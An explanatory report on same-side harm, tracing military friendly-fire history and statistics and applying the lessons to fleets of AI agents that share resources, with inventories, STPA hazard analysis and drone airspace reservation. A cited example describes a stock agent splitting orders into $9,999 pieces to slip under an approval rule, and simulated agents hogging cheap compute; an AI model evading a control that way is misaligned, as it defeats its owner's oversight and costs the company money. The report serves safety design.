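# Preventing autonomous systems on the same side from harming each other

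## What same-side harm is and what the military record shows

In a US Navy test in 2025, one Navy drone boat rammed another. When two AI coding programs working for one developer edit the same file at the same time, whichever saves last overwrites the other's edits. Both are examples of same-side harm, which is damage that one system does to another, or to its work, when both serve the same principal and neither intends to harm that principal. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, such as an army, a company or a single user. Armed forces have known a version of the problem for centuries and call it friendly fire or fratricide, meaning the killing, wounding or destruction of one's own forces by mistake.

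The newer versions of same-side harm involve AI agents and swarms. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files or calling other software. A swarm is a group of robots or drones that coordinate among themselves, with no person steering each one.

Other kinds of damage can look like same-side harm from outside. If an intruder takes over an agent and makes it delete a colleague's files, that is an attack, and the remedy is security. If two shops' pricing programs undercut each other, each is doing its job for a different principal. An agent with the wrong goal would do damage even without another system nearby. A rough test for same-side harm is whether each system's actions would have been fine had it been alone, as they usually would in such cases.

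Same-side harm includes some cases in which people knowingly fire on their own side. *Who Goes There* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress on friendly fire, describes German ground troops in France in 1940 who fired on Luftwaffe aircraft that were attacking them, knowing that the aircraft were German. The US Army would not call that fratricide, because its definition, reprinted in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective* (1992), requires an intent to kill the enemy. It is still same-side harm, because the gunners wanted to stop the planes and had no wish to hurt Germany.

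### Why a shared goal is not enough

Each system sees only part of the situation, and the right move for one depends on what the others know and are about to do. Hillman (1993), in *Task Force 1-41 Infantry*, describes a friendly-fire incident in a force he commanded during the 1991 Gulf War. Eight days before the incident, his officers met the commanders of the Apache helicopters that would support them. They handed over their map overlays, discussed friendly fire and the effect of ground radars on the helicopters' warning receivers, and arranged for the crews to look at each other's vehicles through thermal sights. On the night of 16 February, the Apaches came to hunt some enemy vehicles, and Hillman's scouts had orders to switch off a nearby radar. The radar crew's radio was dead, so a sergeant drove over and watched the crew switch the radar off. Within minutes, two Apache missiles hit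 the sergeant's vehicle and the radar carrier, killing two men and injuring six. The Center for Army Lessons Learned attributed the Army's two air-to-ground incidents of that war mainly to confusion about relative positions, compounded by misidentification.

Same-side harm is a coordination failure, meaning a bad joint result among systems that share a goal but act on different information or incompatible plans. Incompatible plans can cause it even when everyone follows the rules. In Normandy in 1944, American troops marked their own positions with yellow smoke, which the Royal Air Force was using to mark targets. One witness recalled that the more smoke the troops burned, the more the aircraft bombed them.

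Software agents have the same problem with shared state, the data or settings that several agents can read and change, such as a code repository or a server configuration. An agent might read a setting, work for ten minutes, and then write back a change based on the value it read. If another agent changed the setting in the meantime, the first agent acted on a stale read, meaning information that had become out of date since it was read. The Amazon cloud outage of 2025 arose from a similar conflict between automated processes. Two standard remedies are locks and optimistic concurrency control. A lock gives one agent sole use of an object until the agent releases it. Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks, then rejects a change if the data it relied on has since changed. Either can help make the outcome serializable, which means the same as if the agents had acted one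 after another in some order.

The military counterparts are deconfliction and identification friend or foe (IFF). Deconfliction means arranging activities so that they do not meet in the same place, at the same time or on the same object. IFF is the equipment and procedure a system uses to prove to another that it is friendly.

### How often armed forces hit their own side

For years, the accepted estimate was that friendly fire caused about 2 percent of battle casualties. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Shrader, in a 1982 study for the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, collected 269 incidents from the World Wars, Korea and Vietnam and judged the share to be slightly under 2 percent. A collection of incidents cannot support such a rate, because nobody knows how many others went unrecorded. Shrader later told a newspaper that the figure was not scientifically derived. Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly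 Fire*, traced the figure to a French general, Alexandre Percin. A 1915 hospital survey had found that French guns caused 2.2 percent of the artillery wounds among the patients. Percin thought this was "certainly far below reality" but used it because neither side in a dispute over blame would contest it. A US Infantry School textbook repeated his estimate without mentioning that he thought it was too low.

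In *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* (1994), Steinweg used medical records to estimate that friendly fire caused 10 to 15 percent of casualties across the twentieth century. Doctors had sometimes recorded who fired the shot, usually while studying something else, such as body armour. The early evidence is thin. In one First World War aid-station log, for example, 8 of 82 combat casualties are listed as friendly fire. The later surveys are much better. Sa'adah, of the Army Surgeon General's office, had already recalculated their figures under the Army's narrow definition, which excludes cases such as a soldier whose submachine gun fired when its trigger caught on a twig.

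| Survey | How investigators attributed the wounds | Casualties | Share from own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | A battalion surgeon kept a diary and interviewed survivors | 353 | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | A medical team used interviews, X-rays, recovered projectiles and autopsies | 1,778 | 12% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | Count of wounds from four weapon types that the enemy seldom had | 5,993 | 11% |
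| Gulf War, 1991 | Incident investigations, with forensic traces | 615 | 17% |

The Vietnam figure is crude and could be too low or too high. It leaves out grenades and mortars, which often hit friendly troops, but it may also count some enemy fire as friendly, because the Viet Cong captured some American rifles. All three older surveys also cover only part of a war, mostly infantry fighting in jungle. They provide enough evidence to reject the two percent figure, but nobody collected the data needed to determine whether 10 to 15 percent held for whole wars.

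In the Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American deaths (24 percent) and 72 of 467 American wounded (15 percent), or 107 of 615 casualties. Some official counts put total casualties at 613, which hardly affects the rates. Writers often compare the 24 percent with older rates for all casualties, which exaggerates the increase. The share was higher for vehicles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991), American ground units destroyed 27 of their own tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, 77 percent of the Army's materiel losses.

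Training centres offer cleaner data because instruments record who shot whom. At the National Training Center in California, units fight with lasers instead of ammunition. Steinweg reports that between 1986 and 1990 an average of 11 percent of direct-fire shots there were aimed at friendly forces, ranging from 5.6 percent in one type of defence to 25.4 percent in deliberate attacks. The Center for Army Lessons Learned is more cautious about the same records. It gives a figure of 10.9 percent under some conditions, puts the friendly share of recorded hits at about 5 percent, and warns that the computers captured only a fraction of the shooting. An earlier RAND study at the same site found that friendly direct fire caused at least 1 percent of a visiting unit's vehicle losses. At the Joint Readiness Training Center, where infantry train in woodland, friendly fire caused about 7 percent of casualties.

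### Why the percentage misleads

The same training ground therefore gives a rate of 1, 5 or 11 percent, depending on what is counted in the numerator and denominator. The usual rate is *F* / (*F* + *E*), where *F* is the casualties a force inflicts on itself and *E* is those the enemy inflicts. This rate rises whenever *E* falls, even if *F* stays the same. In the Gulf War *F* was 107 and *E* was 508, a rate of 17 percent. If Iraqi forces had inflicted ten times as many casualties and *F* had stayed the same, the rate would have been 107 in 5,187, or 2.1 percent, which is the old textbook figure. A harder fight would probably have produced more American mistakes too, but the calculation shows how much the enemy's weakness raised the rate.

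The extreme case is Kiska, an Aleutian island where 35,000 American and Canadian troops landed in dense fog in August 1943. They fought for a day and suffered 28 dead and 50 wounded. There were no Japanese on the island, so Steinweg puts the friendly-fire rate at 100 percent. The RAND figure for the training centre is near the low end. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests one reason is that the centre's resident opposing force trains on the same ground all year and inflicts heavy losses.

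Better forensics also raise the recorded rate. In the Gulf only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit. Earlier wars rarely left such evidence. One exception was a night battle off Guadalcanal, after which the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells loaded with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser. Even the 1991 count is probably a minimum. Sa'adah points out that the Gulf figures came from investigations of particular incidents, whereas a proper survey determines the origin of every wound.

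The Center for Army Lessons Learned prefers to calculate the fratricide rate as a share of all casualties American forces inflicted, both friendly and enemy. Including some 20,000 enemy casualties puts the Gulf War rate well below 1 percent. Steinweg argues that an Iraqi soldier bombed 200 miles behind the lines was never a target for American ground troops, so he should not count in their denominator. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a later chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, says the choice of denominator depends on the war. Against an equal opponent, relative losses help decide who wins, so it makes sense to compare fratricide with enemy casualties. When victory is hardly in doubt, what matters is the number of lives lost, so fratricide's share of one's own casualties is the better measure.

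These choices affect claims of progress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking* cites a preliminary analysis in which fratricide caused about 11 percent of 115 American battle deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, against 24 percent in 1991, and treats this as a notable improvement. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence researchers, list 19 friendly-fire deaths among 139 American deaths of all kinds during the 2003 invasion. Excluding accidents, the share is 17 percent. For the British it was 6 of 14, too few deaths for a percentage to mean much. A better measure for a fleet of AI agents would be collisions per thousand opportunities for one, such as edits to shared files.

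### Three groups of causes

*Fratricide*, a companion chapter from the Army's lessons-learned centre, sorts causes under two main headings, situational awareness and positive identification. Situational awareness means knowing one's own position and those of friends and the enemy. Failures include poor navigation, late reports and plans that never reached the people who needed them. Positive identification means telling friend from foe through a weapon's sight. The remaining causes are weapons errors and lapses of discipline. The Office of Technology Assessment divides the causes into accidents and failures of command and control, fire discipline, navigation and identification. The two schemes can be combined into three groups with little loss of detail.

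Some same-side harm comes from **mistaken identity**. In May 1941, torpedo planes from the British carrier *Ark Royal* attacked the British cruiser *Sheffield* because their crews expected to find the German battleship *Bismarck*, although the two ships looked nothing alike. A good judgement does have to take account of expectations, in the form of the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are hostile. Errors arise when the assumed rate does not fit the place. Patriot missile batteries also misidentified the allied aircraft they shot down in 2003.

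Some same-side harm happens because the attacker loses track of position or plan. Navy dive-bombers sent against the Japanese on the Pacific island of Tanambogo bombed the island next to it and killed three Marines. Nobody had mistaken a Marine for a Japanese soldier. RAND researchers examined 18 cases of friendly direct fire at the National Training Center and found that knowing the location of a neighbouring unit would have stopped the shooter in half of them, and knowing the location of an isolated friendly vehicle would have done so in a third. The shooter would have needed an identification friend or foe (IFF) device only in the remaining sixth, where friendly vehicles were close to the enemy.

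Some same-side harm comes from loss of control over weapons. In July 1943, commanders warned Allied ships and troops at Sicily that 144 transport planes were coming to reinforce the landings. A lone machine-gunner opened fire anyway, everyone else joined in, and they shot down 23 planes. A hardware failure can also trigger the loss of control. Near Saint-Lô in July 1944, a faulty rack on a lead bomber released its load early, and the other 15 bombers in the group dropped theirs at once because the procedure was to release when the leader did. The bombs killed 25 American soldiers and wounded 131.

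Most incidents fit more than one group. A gunner who has lost his bearings points his weapon at friends, but he still has to misidentify them before he fires, so an analyst must decide which error to count. Gadsden and Outteridge avoid that choice by counting every contributing factor. Across ten incidents between 1991 and 2003, analysts working mainly from official inquiries logged 200 factors. Communication and information was the largest category, with 42. Command and control had 27, procedures also had 27, misidentification had 25, and equipment had only 5. The sample is small and the analysts assigned categories by judgement, but the result fits the RAND cases, where identification is a real problem but seldom the only one.

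A reported shift in the causes of friendly fire is harder to trust. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2002) reports that misidentification rose from 26 percent of friendly-fire losses in earlier wars to 39 percent in the Gulf War, while coordination problems fell from 45 percent in 1941–72 to 25 percent. The earlier figures come from a US Army chart, reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment, that counts incidents rather than losses. The chart covers 58 direct-fire incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and leaves out artillery and bombing, which caused most friendly fire in those wars.

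The Gulf War figures, 39 and 25 percent, have no such known origin, and StrategyPage cites no source for them. They may come from sorting the Pentagon's public list of 28 Gulf War incidents by cause, since 11 and 7 out of 28 are 39 and 25 percent. If so, the comparison sets direct fire on land against a list that includes air strikes and incidents at sea, and reclassifying four entries would eliminate the rise in misidentification. A rise is plausible, because gunners in 1991 could hit targets well beyond the distance at which they could recognise them, but these figures do not establish one.

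### What carries over to AI agents

All three groups of causes apply to armed drones largely unchanged. Of the three, the second applies best to agents that edit code or manage servers. These agents rarely meet an enemy, and mistaken identity takes a milder form, in which an agent treats a colleague's legitimate change as a fault and undoes it.

Preventing same-side harm is in some respects much easier for owners of autonomous agents than for a general. Owners can log an agent's actions, which removes the doubt about who fired. Logs also record near misses, which armed forces seldom hear about because, as Gadsden and Outteridge note, the people responsible are unlikely to admit them. An owner can restore an overwritten file, but can't undo a sent payment, a leaked password or the sinking of a boat. Owners can also copy an agent, so a correction reaches every copy at once and testers can run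 the same encounter thousands of times. But identical agents share their flaws, so if one misreads a situation, they all may, much as one faulty bomb rack led sixteen bombers to drop their bombs.

Speed and numbers make same-side harm harder to prevent among autonomous agents. On Guam in August 1944, two American battalions mistook each other's fire for Japanese fire and escalated from mortars to tanks. They discovered the mistake partly because both asked the same artillery unit to shell the other. Two agents that keep reversing each other's changes are in a similar loop, and they could repeat it hundreds of times before a person sees both requests. The number of possible encounters also grows faster than the number of agents, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

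The Office of Technology Assessment argues that stricter precautions reduce losses from friendly fire but, past some point, cause a larger increase in losses inflicted by the enemy, so total casualties are lowest somewhere between no precautions and the strictest ones. The same tradeoff should hold for software. Making agents wait for a lock on everything they touch prevents them from overwriting each other's work, but it also greatly reduces how much they finish.

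## Listing the ways the systems can harm each other

Precautions slow a fleet down, so before deciding where to apply them, an owner needs to know which encounters between systems are dangerous. The owner can find out by writing an inventory before deployment that lists, for each system, what it can change, what it relies on and who commands it. For each pair of systems, the owner then checks whether either can change something that the other relies on or also changes. Finally, for each shared resource, such as a budget or a login service, the owner asks what would happen if all the systems used it at once.

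The number of pairs to check grows quickly, since 5 systems make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. At 20 minutes a pair, checking takes a little over three hours for 5 systems and about 63 hours for 20. The owner can skip pairs that have nothing in common, provided the inventory is accurate. The inventory should therefore list what each system's account permits, which is often far more than its job requires. For example, an agent that removes idle machines may have an account that can also delete databases.

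### Five agents in one company

Suppose a company runs five agents, for releasing software, cutting cloud costs, security, database maintenance and testing. Its inventory might look like this.

| Agent | Can change | Relies on | Commanded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Software and settings on the live servers | Test results, spare machines, working passwords | Product team |
| Cost | Number and size of rented machines, stored files | Usage figures, labels showing who owns each machine | Finance |
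| Security | Passwords, network access, security patches | Activity logs, a record of normal behaviour | Security team |
| Database | Structure, location and backups of the data | Disk space, quiet hours, working passwords | Data team |
| Testing | Test machines and test data | Reserved machines, a copy of the database, software that stays the same during a test | Product team |

Each of the ten pairs turns out to have at least one plausible harm.

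| Pair | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Cost and testing | The testing agent reserves a machine for midnight. The cost agent finds it idle at eleven and deletes it. |
| Cost and release | The release agent starts new servers before moving customers to them. The cost agent deletes them because they have no traffic. |
| Cost and security | The cost agent deletes old logs that the security agent needs to trace a break-in. |
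| Cost and database | The cost agent moves the database to a smaller machine at night, just as the database agent begins its heaviest work. |
| Security and release | The security agent changes a password halfway through a release, and half the servers start with the old one. |
| Security and database | A nightly backup looks like data theft, so the security agent cuts off the database agent partway through. |
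| Security and testing | A test with heavy simulated traffic looks like an attack, so the security agent blocks the test machines. |
| Database and release | The release agent installs software that needs a new column before the database agent has added it. |
| Database and testing | The database agent refreshes the test data during a test, and sound software fails. |
| Release and testing | The release agent updates a test machine during a test, so the result applies to neither version. |

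No agent malfunctions in any of these cases. Some cases matter more than others, and it makes sense to start with damage the company can't undo. Nobody can recreate the deleted logs, for example, while the testing agent can get another machine in minutes.

### Looking for unsafe commands

A list like this depends on the imagination of whoever writes it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes the search for harms more systematic. An analyst using STPA starts from the commands that people and machines give and asks when each would be unsafe. Older methods of hazard analysis mostly start from a broken part and work out what the breakage would cause.

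Accidents can happen even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile instead. It had been designed to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases, but apparently no one involved knew this.

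*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what, identifies the unsafe commands, and works out how each could happen. Thomas (2013) gives four kinds of unsafe command for the third step, and the table applies them to the company's cost agent.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
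|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The cost agent leaves a runaway test going, and the company reaches its limit on machines before the release agent can start new servers. |
| An unsafe command is given | The cost agent deletes a machine that the testing agent has reserved. |
| A command comes too early or too late | The cost agent checks usage at eleven but deletes the machine at midnight, after the test has started. |
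| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The cost agent bans new machines for the weekend and leaves the ban on during Monday's release. |

The fourth step often leads to a controller's picture of what it controls, which *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) calls the process model. In the cost agent's process model, a machine without traffic is one that nobody needs. The deletion is correct according to that model, so making the agent more reliable would not prevent it.

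Leveson, drawing on the accident researcher Jacques Leplat, also describes two arrangements in which controllers are especially likely to clash. In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same object. The cost and release agents overlap because both can change the number of servers. Leplat cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of incidents with material damage happened where groups worked on the same thing, although these were a small share of all work areas. In a boundary area, two controllers run separate processes that meet. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. The company's security and database agents could likewise each wait for the other to replace an expired database password.

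Such problems get worse the higher up the nearest common manager is, so the inventory's last column matters here. The product team commands both the release and testing agents and can settle a clash between them in an afternoon. Finance and the security team may have no common manager below the chief executive.

Andrew Kopeikin at MIT has extended STPA to teams of collaborating controllers. In his extension, the analyst also looks for unsafe combinations of commands. For example, if a database has two copies, an agent can safely restart either one, but two agents cut customers off if they each restart a different copy at once. With two agents and one command each, there are four combinations to check: both agents act, neither acts, only the first acts, or only the second acts.

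According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. Both helped develop the method, and a longer list of scenarios does not prove that fewer accidents follow. STPA also still depends on the analyst. Thomas revised the fourth step in 2025, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

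### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The aircraft belonged to the same operation, which protected Kurdish refugees and enforced a no-fly zone against Iraq. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, notes that the Air Force's investigators focused on command and control problems, which Leveson's analysis traces in detail.

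The commanders had foreseen the risk of friendly fire. Fighters were to stay above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400, and every aircraft carried identification equipment. Fighter pilots had to report any unidentified aircraft they were intercepting to an officer on the radar plane that tracked the traffic.

The F-15 pilots nevertheless had good reason to expect no other coalition aircraft in the zone. Their orders barred all others from entering until fighters had searched it, and nobody had told them that the Army helicopters were exempt. The day's schedule listed the F-15s as the first to enter. It gave no times for the helicopters, because Army crews often learned their exact route too late to include it. The route for this flight had been approved the day before, but the news never reached the people who wrote the schedule. An F-16 squadron across the street did receive helicopter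 flight times, because its staff went and collected them.

The two groups of pilots could not hear each other either. The helicopters' radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming system, so commanders had told the helicopter crews to stay on a separate frequency as a safety measure. The F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft for which they should switch that system off, but the Black Hawk was not on it. The Army's copy of the daily orders also omitted the identification code for use inside the zone, so the helicopters sent the wrong one. An Air Force task force later concluded that the F-15s should have received a reply anyway, and nobody has fully explained why they did not.

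Aboard the radar plane, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. The first was supposed to hand aircraft over at the border, but by custom he kept the helicopters because they usually went only a short way in. That morning they flew much deeper. The helicopter crew reported going from "Whiskey" to "Lima", but the first controller did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up. Mountains then hid the helicopters from radar, and he removed their symbol from the screen. The surveillance officer believed she was responsible only for aircraft south of the zone, while her colleagues thought she was tracking unknown aircraft everywhere.

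When the lead F-15 pilot reported a radar contact, a controller replied that there was nothing there. After a second report, he was told there was a radar return, but not warned that it might be friendly. The pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. The helicopters had external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds and did not appear in his training pictures. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", and later testified that he meant only that he could see two aircraft. The two pilots fired about seven minutes after the first contact, without consulting the officer on the radar plane.

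In STPA's terms, the unsafe command was the order to fire, and the fighter pilots gave it because their process model contained no friendly helicopters. An inventory would have shown that the fighters relied on a schedule that the Army could not complete in time, and that the two groups had no common commander below the head of the task force. This is easy to see in hindsight, but there had been a warning six months earlier, when helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them. The helicopter pilots got compatible radios only after the shootdown.

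### Drifting practice and conflicting rules

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998) reports that a court-martial acquitted the only officer tried, and that ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. In his book on the shootdown, Scott Snook looked beyond individual blame and argued that practice had drifted from the written rules. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, which does no harm while the units seldom depend on each other. When they suddenly have to depend on each other, each expects the others to be following the original rules. The radar crew's custom of keeping the helicopters is a clear example of this drift.

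Leveson agrees that practice drifted, but disputes some of Snook's explanations. A radar console had failed that morning, so the controller tracking the helicopters had moved away from the colleague responsible for the zone. Snook thought this explained why the colleague knew nothing about them. Leveson replies that controllers did not hand helicopters over even when they sat side by side, and that this one did not know where the helicopters were anyway. Snook also pointed out that the crew had never trained together. Leveson finds this explanation unconvincing because experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about who was responsible for helicopters. She blames the commanders above them, who had never settled the matter.

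Leveson makes the stronger case, and the radio frequency is the best evidence for it. The helicopter crews used the frequency their commanders had given them and the identification code in their copy of the orders. The problem was that the fighter pilots had different rules, not that the crews had drifted from any rule they knew of. Leveson found the explanation for the frequency in a book by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims, who had attended the hearings. Neither Snook nor the official report mentions this explanation.

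The two accounts suggest different checks for a company with AI agents. The company should compare each agent's logs with its instructions to find drift, and compare the agents' instructions with each other to find conflicting rules.

Leveson's account has weaknesses too. Much of the testimony came from people who faced prosecution, and she warns that some of it changed over time. She also analysed the accident after it happened, which is much easier than predicting one.

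### Failure modes of AI agents with one owner

A company with AI agents can also draw on a published list of failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six failures that can occur even when one organisation controls every agent.

Three of them are close to the harms in the company's table:

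- **Communication failures.** An agent that runs a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A publicity agent announces that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
- **Deficient theory of mind**, meaning that agents fail to account for what others know or will do. One agent orders stock for an expected rush while another raises the price by 250 percent, which kills the demand.
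- **Mixed motives.** A stock agent orders generously to avoid shortages, and a cash agent delays the orders to save money. When the cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits them into orders of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, although both agents meet their targets.

The others concern errors that spread or that agents share. In a cascading failure, one agent misreads 10.5 thousand units as 105 thousand, and others order materials and book lorries for the larger number. In a monoculture collapse, agents built on the same model all miss the same fraud. Conformity bias leads agents to adopt another agent's mistake instead of challenging it. The inventory needs another column for each agent's underlying model, because asking what each agent can change would not reveal a shared blind spot.

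These examples are invented, and the report does not estimate how common the failures are. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. The researchers simulated 15 group risks, including duplicated work, obedience to outdated instructions and competition for cheap computing time. In the computing-time simulation, agents could pay for a place in the queue, and some repeatedly took the cheap slots while others' jobs went unfinished. Telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough. The researchers designed each simulation so that the harm was possible, so how often it occurred there is weak evidence of how often it would occur in a real company.

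### What the list misses

Some harms occur only when three systems act together. Suppose the company's website runs on three servers and needs at least one. The release agent restarts one, the security agent patches another and the cost agent replaces the third. Any two of these actions leave a server running, but all three together take the website down. Leveson and Thomas list pairwise checking among the assumptions of traditional analysis that can fail in complex systems. Checking every possible group is seldom practical, because *n* systems form 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1 groups of two or more, which is 26 groups for 5 systems and 1,048,555 for 20. Checking shared resources catches many of these harms with much less work, but only if someone has listed "servers running" as a resource.

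The list also goes out of date. A new model version can change how an agent behaves towards all the others, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, advise retesting any agent after a software update. In a fleet of 20, an update to one agent means rechecking 19 pairs, while an update to a model they all share means rechecking all 190. Agents may also start other agents that nobody has listed. Reid and colleagues also point out that a customer or supplier may begin using an agent of its own. The company then has an agent in its system that it does not control.

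Writing down why each pair seemed safe helps people notice when the reason no longer holds. The radar crew's custom was reasonable as long as the helicopters stayed near the border, but the crew had no written guidance stating this condition.

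## Separating the systems in space, time and tasks

Once an owner knows which encounters between systems are dangerous, the simplest protection is to prevent them. Two drones that never fly in the same place at the same time can't collide, even if neither has any information about the other. But when a system isn't using the place or time reserved for it, that capacity sits idle because no other system can use it.

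The most basic way armed forces keep units apart is the boundary, a line on the map that divides one unit's area from the next. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) quotes the US Army field manual of the time, which let units move within their boundaries "without close coordination with neighboring units" unless ordered otherwise. This reduces the need for communication, but it also means that neighbouring units may be out of touch when one of them strays over the line.

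| Measure | Rule | What stands idle | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Each unit moves and fires on its own side of a line. | A unit with a clear shot across the line has to ask first. | Someone still has the old line, or a unit gets lost. |
| Altitude layer | Helicopters fly low and fighters fly high. | One layer may be empty while another is crowded. | An aircraft changes height to do its job, as the F-15s did over Iraq in 1994. |
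| Time window | One unit leaves an area before the next arrives. | The area is empty between windows and whenever a unit finishes early. | A unit runs late, or somebody is missing from the schedule. |
| No-fire area | Nobody fires into a marked area without permission from the commander who set it. | Guns in range stay silent, and the enemy may shelter there. | The protected troops move, or one of their vehicles breaks down outside the area. |

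### The boundary failure of 27 February 1991

At about 2.30 in the morning on 27 February 1991, soldiers of the US 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment fired on five American engineers guarding a broken-down ammunition carrier in southern Iraq, killing Corporal Lance Fielder and wounding Sergeant James Napier. The engineers were supporting the 1st Armored Division, and the cavalry had crossed into that division's sector.

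The boundary was east–west grid line 50 on the map. Before the ground war, the regiment and the division had agreed on meeting points, exchanged liaison officers, and assigned people and equipment to maintain visual and radio contact along the line. Less than a day into the advance, by mid-morning on 25 February, the division's nearest brigade was 18 kilometres ahead of the cavalry squadron beside it, and the contact lapsed.

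The next day the regiment received orders to take an airfield just north of the line. At least four different map references for the airfield were circulating. The regiment gave its squadrons one that was 500 metres south of the line, and GAO could not establish why. That location was only about 700 metres from where the engineers' carrier broke down that afternoon.

Colonel Douglas Starr, who commanded the regiment, thought the airfield was too close to the line for his units to manoeuvre safely. His staff asked the division for a 5-kilometre buffer zone around it. The division refused because it had supply units in the area, and later refused a second request. The engineers were about 4 kilometres from the airfield, so the buffer would have included them.

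Starr cancelled the artillery targets near or below the line. He also turned the attack to run parallel to the line, and his headquarters told the squadron on that side not to fire across it. The squadron radioed the new instructions to its units while they were moving, but I Troop, the unit closest to the boundary, never received them. Its commander, Captain Bodo Friesen, still had the original plan, which took the squadron 7 kilometres south of the line.

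I Troop came to a fence that was not on its maps and mistook it for the edge of the airfield. Lieutenant Colonel John Daly, the squadron commander, gave the troop permission to enter. The fenced area extended across the boundary, and the real airstrip was about 2 kilometres to the north-east. Friesen had a satellite positioning receiver accurate to 16 metres, and GAO concluded that he would have seen the mistake if he had relied on the receiver and his maps.

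I Troop fired its first shots about a kilometre inside the division's sector. Daly, who did know where the boundary was, crossed it while driving 2.3 kilometres to the scene. An officer announced over the radio that 800 metres remained, and someone answered "Roger", but Daly did not check his position. His gunner killed Fielder about seven minutes after the first shots. The order not to fire across the boundary had no effect, because everyone who fired had already crossed it.

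The Army's second investigator partly blamed the boundary, which he said cut through the southern tip of the objective, contrary to Army doctrine. GAO replied that the airstrip was 900 metres north of the line on the maps in use. I Troop was 2 kilometres off course and would have crossed the line in either case, which shows that a safety margin has to be wider than the navigation errors it is meant to absorb.

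An easy precaution would have been to make every troop commander repeat the new boundary back. I Troop's silence would then have shown that it had not received the message. The Army's investigator and GAO also thought the commanders should have passed on the reason for the refused buffer. An officer who thinks he is under attack may well disregard a grid line, but he is less likely to if he knows that American supply trucks are on the other side.

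### Reserving airspace for drones

Drone operators now separate some of their flights automatically. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) describes the American approach, called unmanned traffic management. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules, and operators coordinate their flights through service suppliers, companies that exchange flight plans with one another. Before a flight, the operator reserves one or more blocks of airspace, each with an outline on the ground, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time.

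The suppliers exchange these plans under a standard from the industry body ASTM (2022). A shared index shows which suppliers have flights in an area. A supplier planning a new flight consults the index, asks those suppliers for details of their flights, and checks for overlaps. When it files its own plan, it must prove that it has seen the latest version of every plan nearby. The index uses optimistic concurrency control, so if one of those plans has changed in the meantime, it rejects the filing and the supplier has to try again.

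Suppose drone A has reserved 60 to 80 metres from 10:00 to 10:10. The operator of drone B wants 75 to 95 metres over the same ground from 10:08 to 10:20. Any overlap runs from the higher floor to the lower ceiling, and from the later start to the earlier end:

- **Altitude:** from max(60, 75) = 75 metres to min(80, 95) = 80 metres
- **Time:** from max(10:00, 10:08) = 10:08 to min(10:10, 10:20) = 10:10

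The two reservations therefore conflict in a layer 5 metres deep for two minutes, which is 5 percent of what A has reserved. The drones might never come close to each other, since A could spend the whole flight at 62 metres, but B still can't reserve the block it requested. There are several ways to fix this.

| Fix | New reservation | Cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay B | B has 75–95 m from 10:10 to 10:22. | B finishes two minutes late. | A overstays its time. |
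| Raise B | B has 80–100 m from 10:08 to 10:20. | B uses slightly more battery power, and other drones lose 95–100 m. | Either drone misjudges its altitude. |
| Split B's block | B has 80–95 m until 10:10, then 75–95 m. | B has less room for two minutes. | B descends too early. |
| Trim A's block | A gives up 75–80 m, or its last two minutes. | Nothing, if A doesn't need them. | A's new limits don't reach the drone. |

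Raising B is the best choice if the extra height is unoccupied, because it causes no delay and doesn't depend on A leaving punctually. However, the two blocks would touch at 80 metres, which is safe only if they already allow for errors in altitude. If they don't, and each drone might be 3 metres too high or too low, B needs a floor of 86 metres, so it would have to rise by 11 metres instead of 5.

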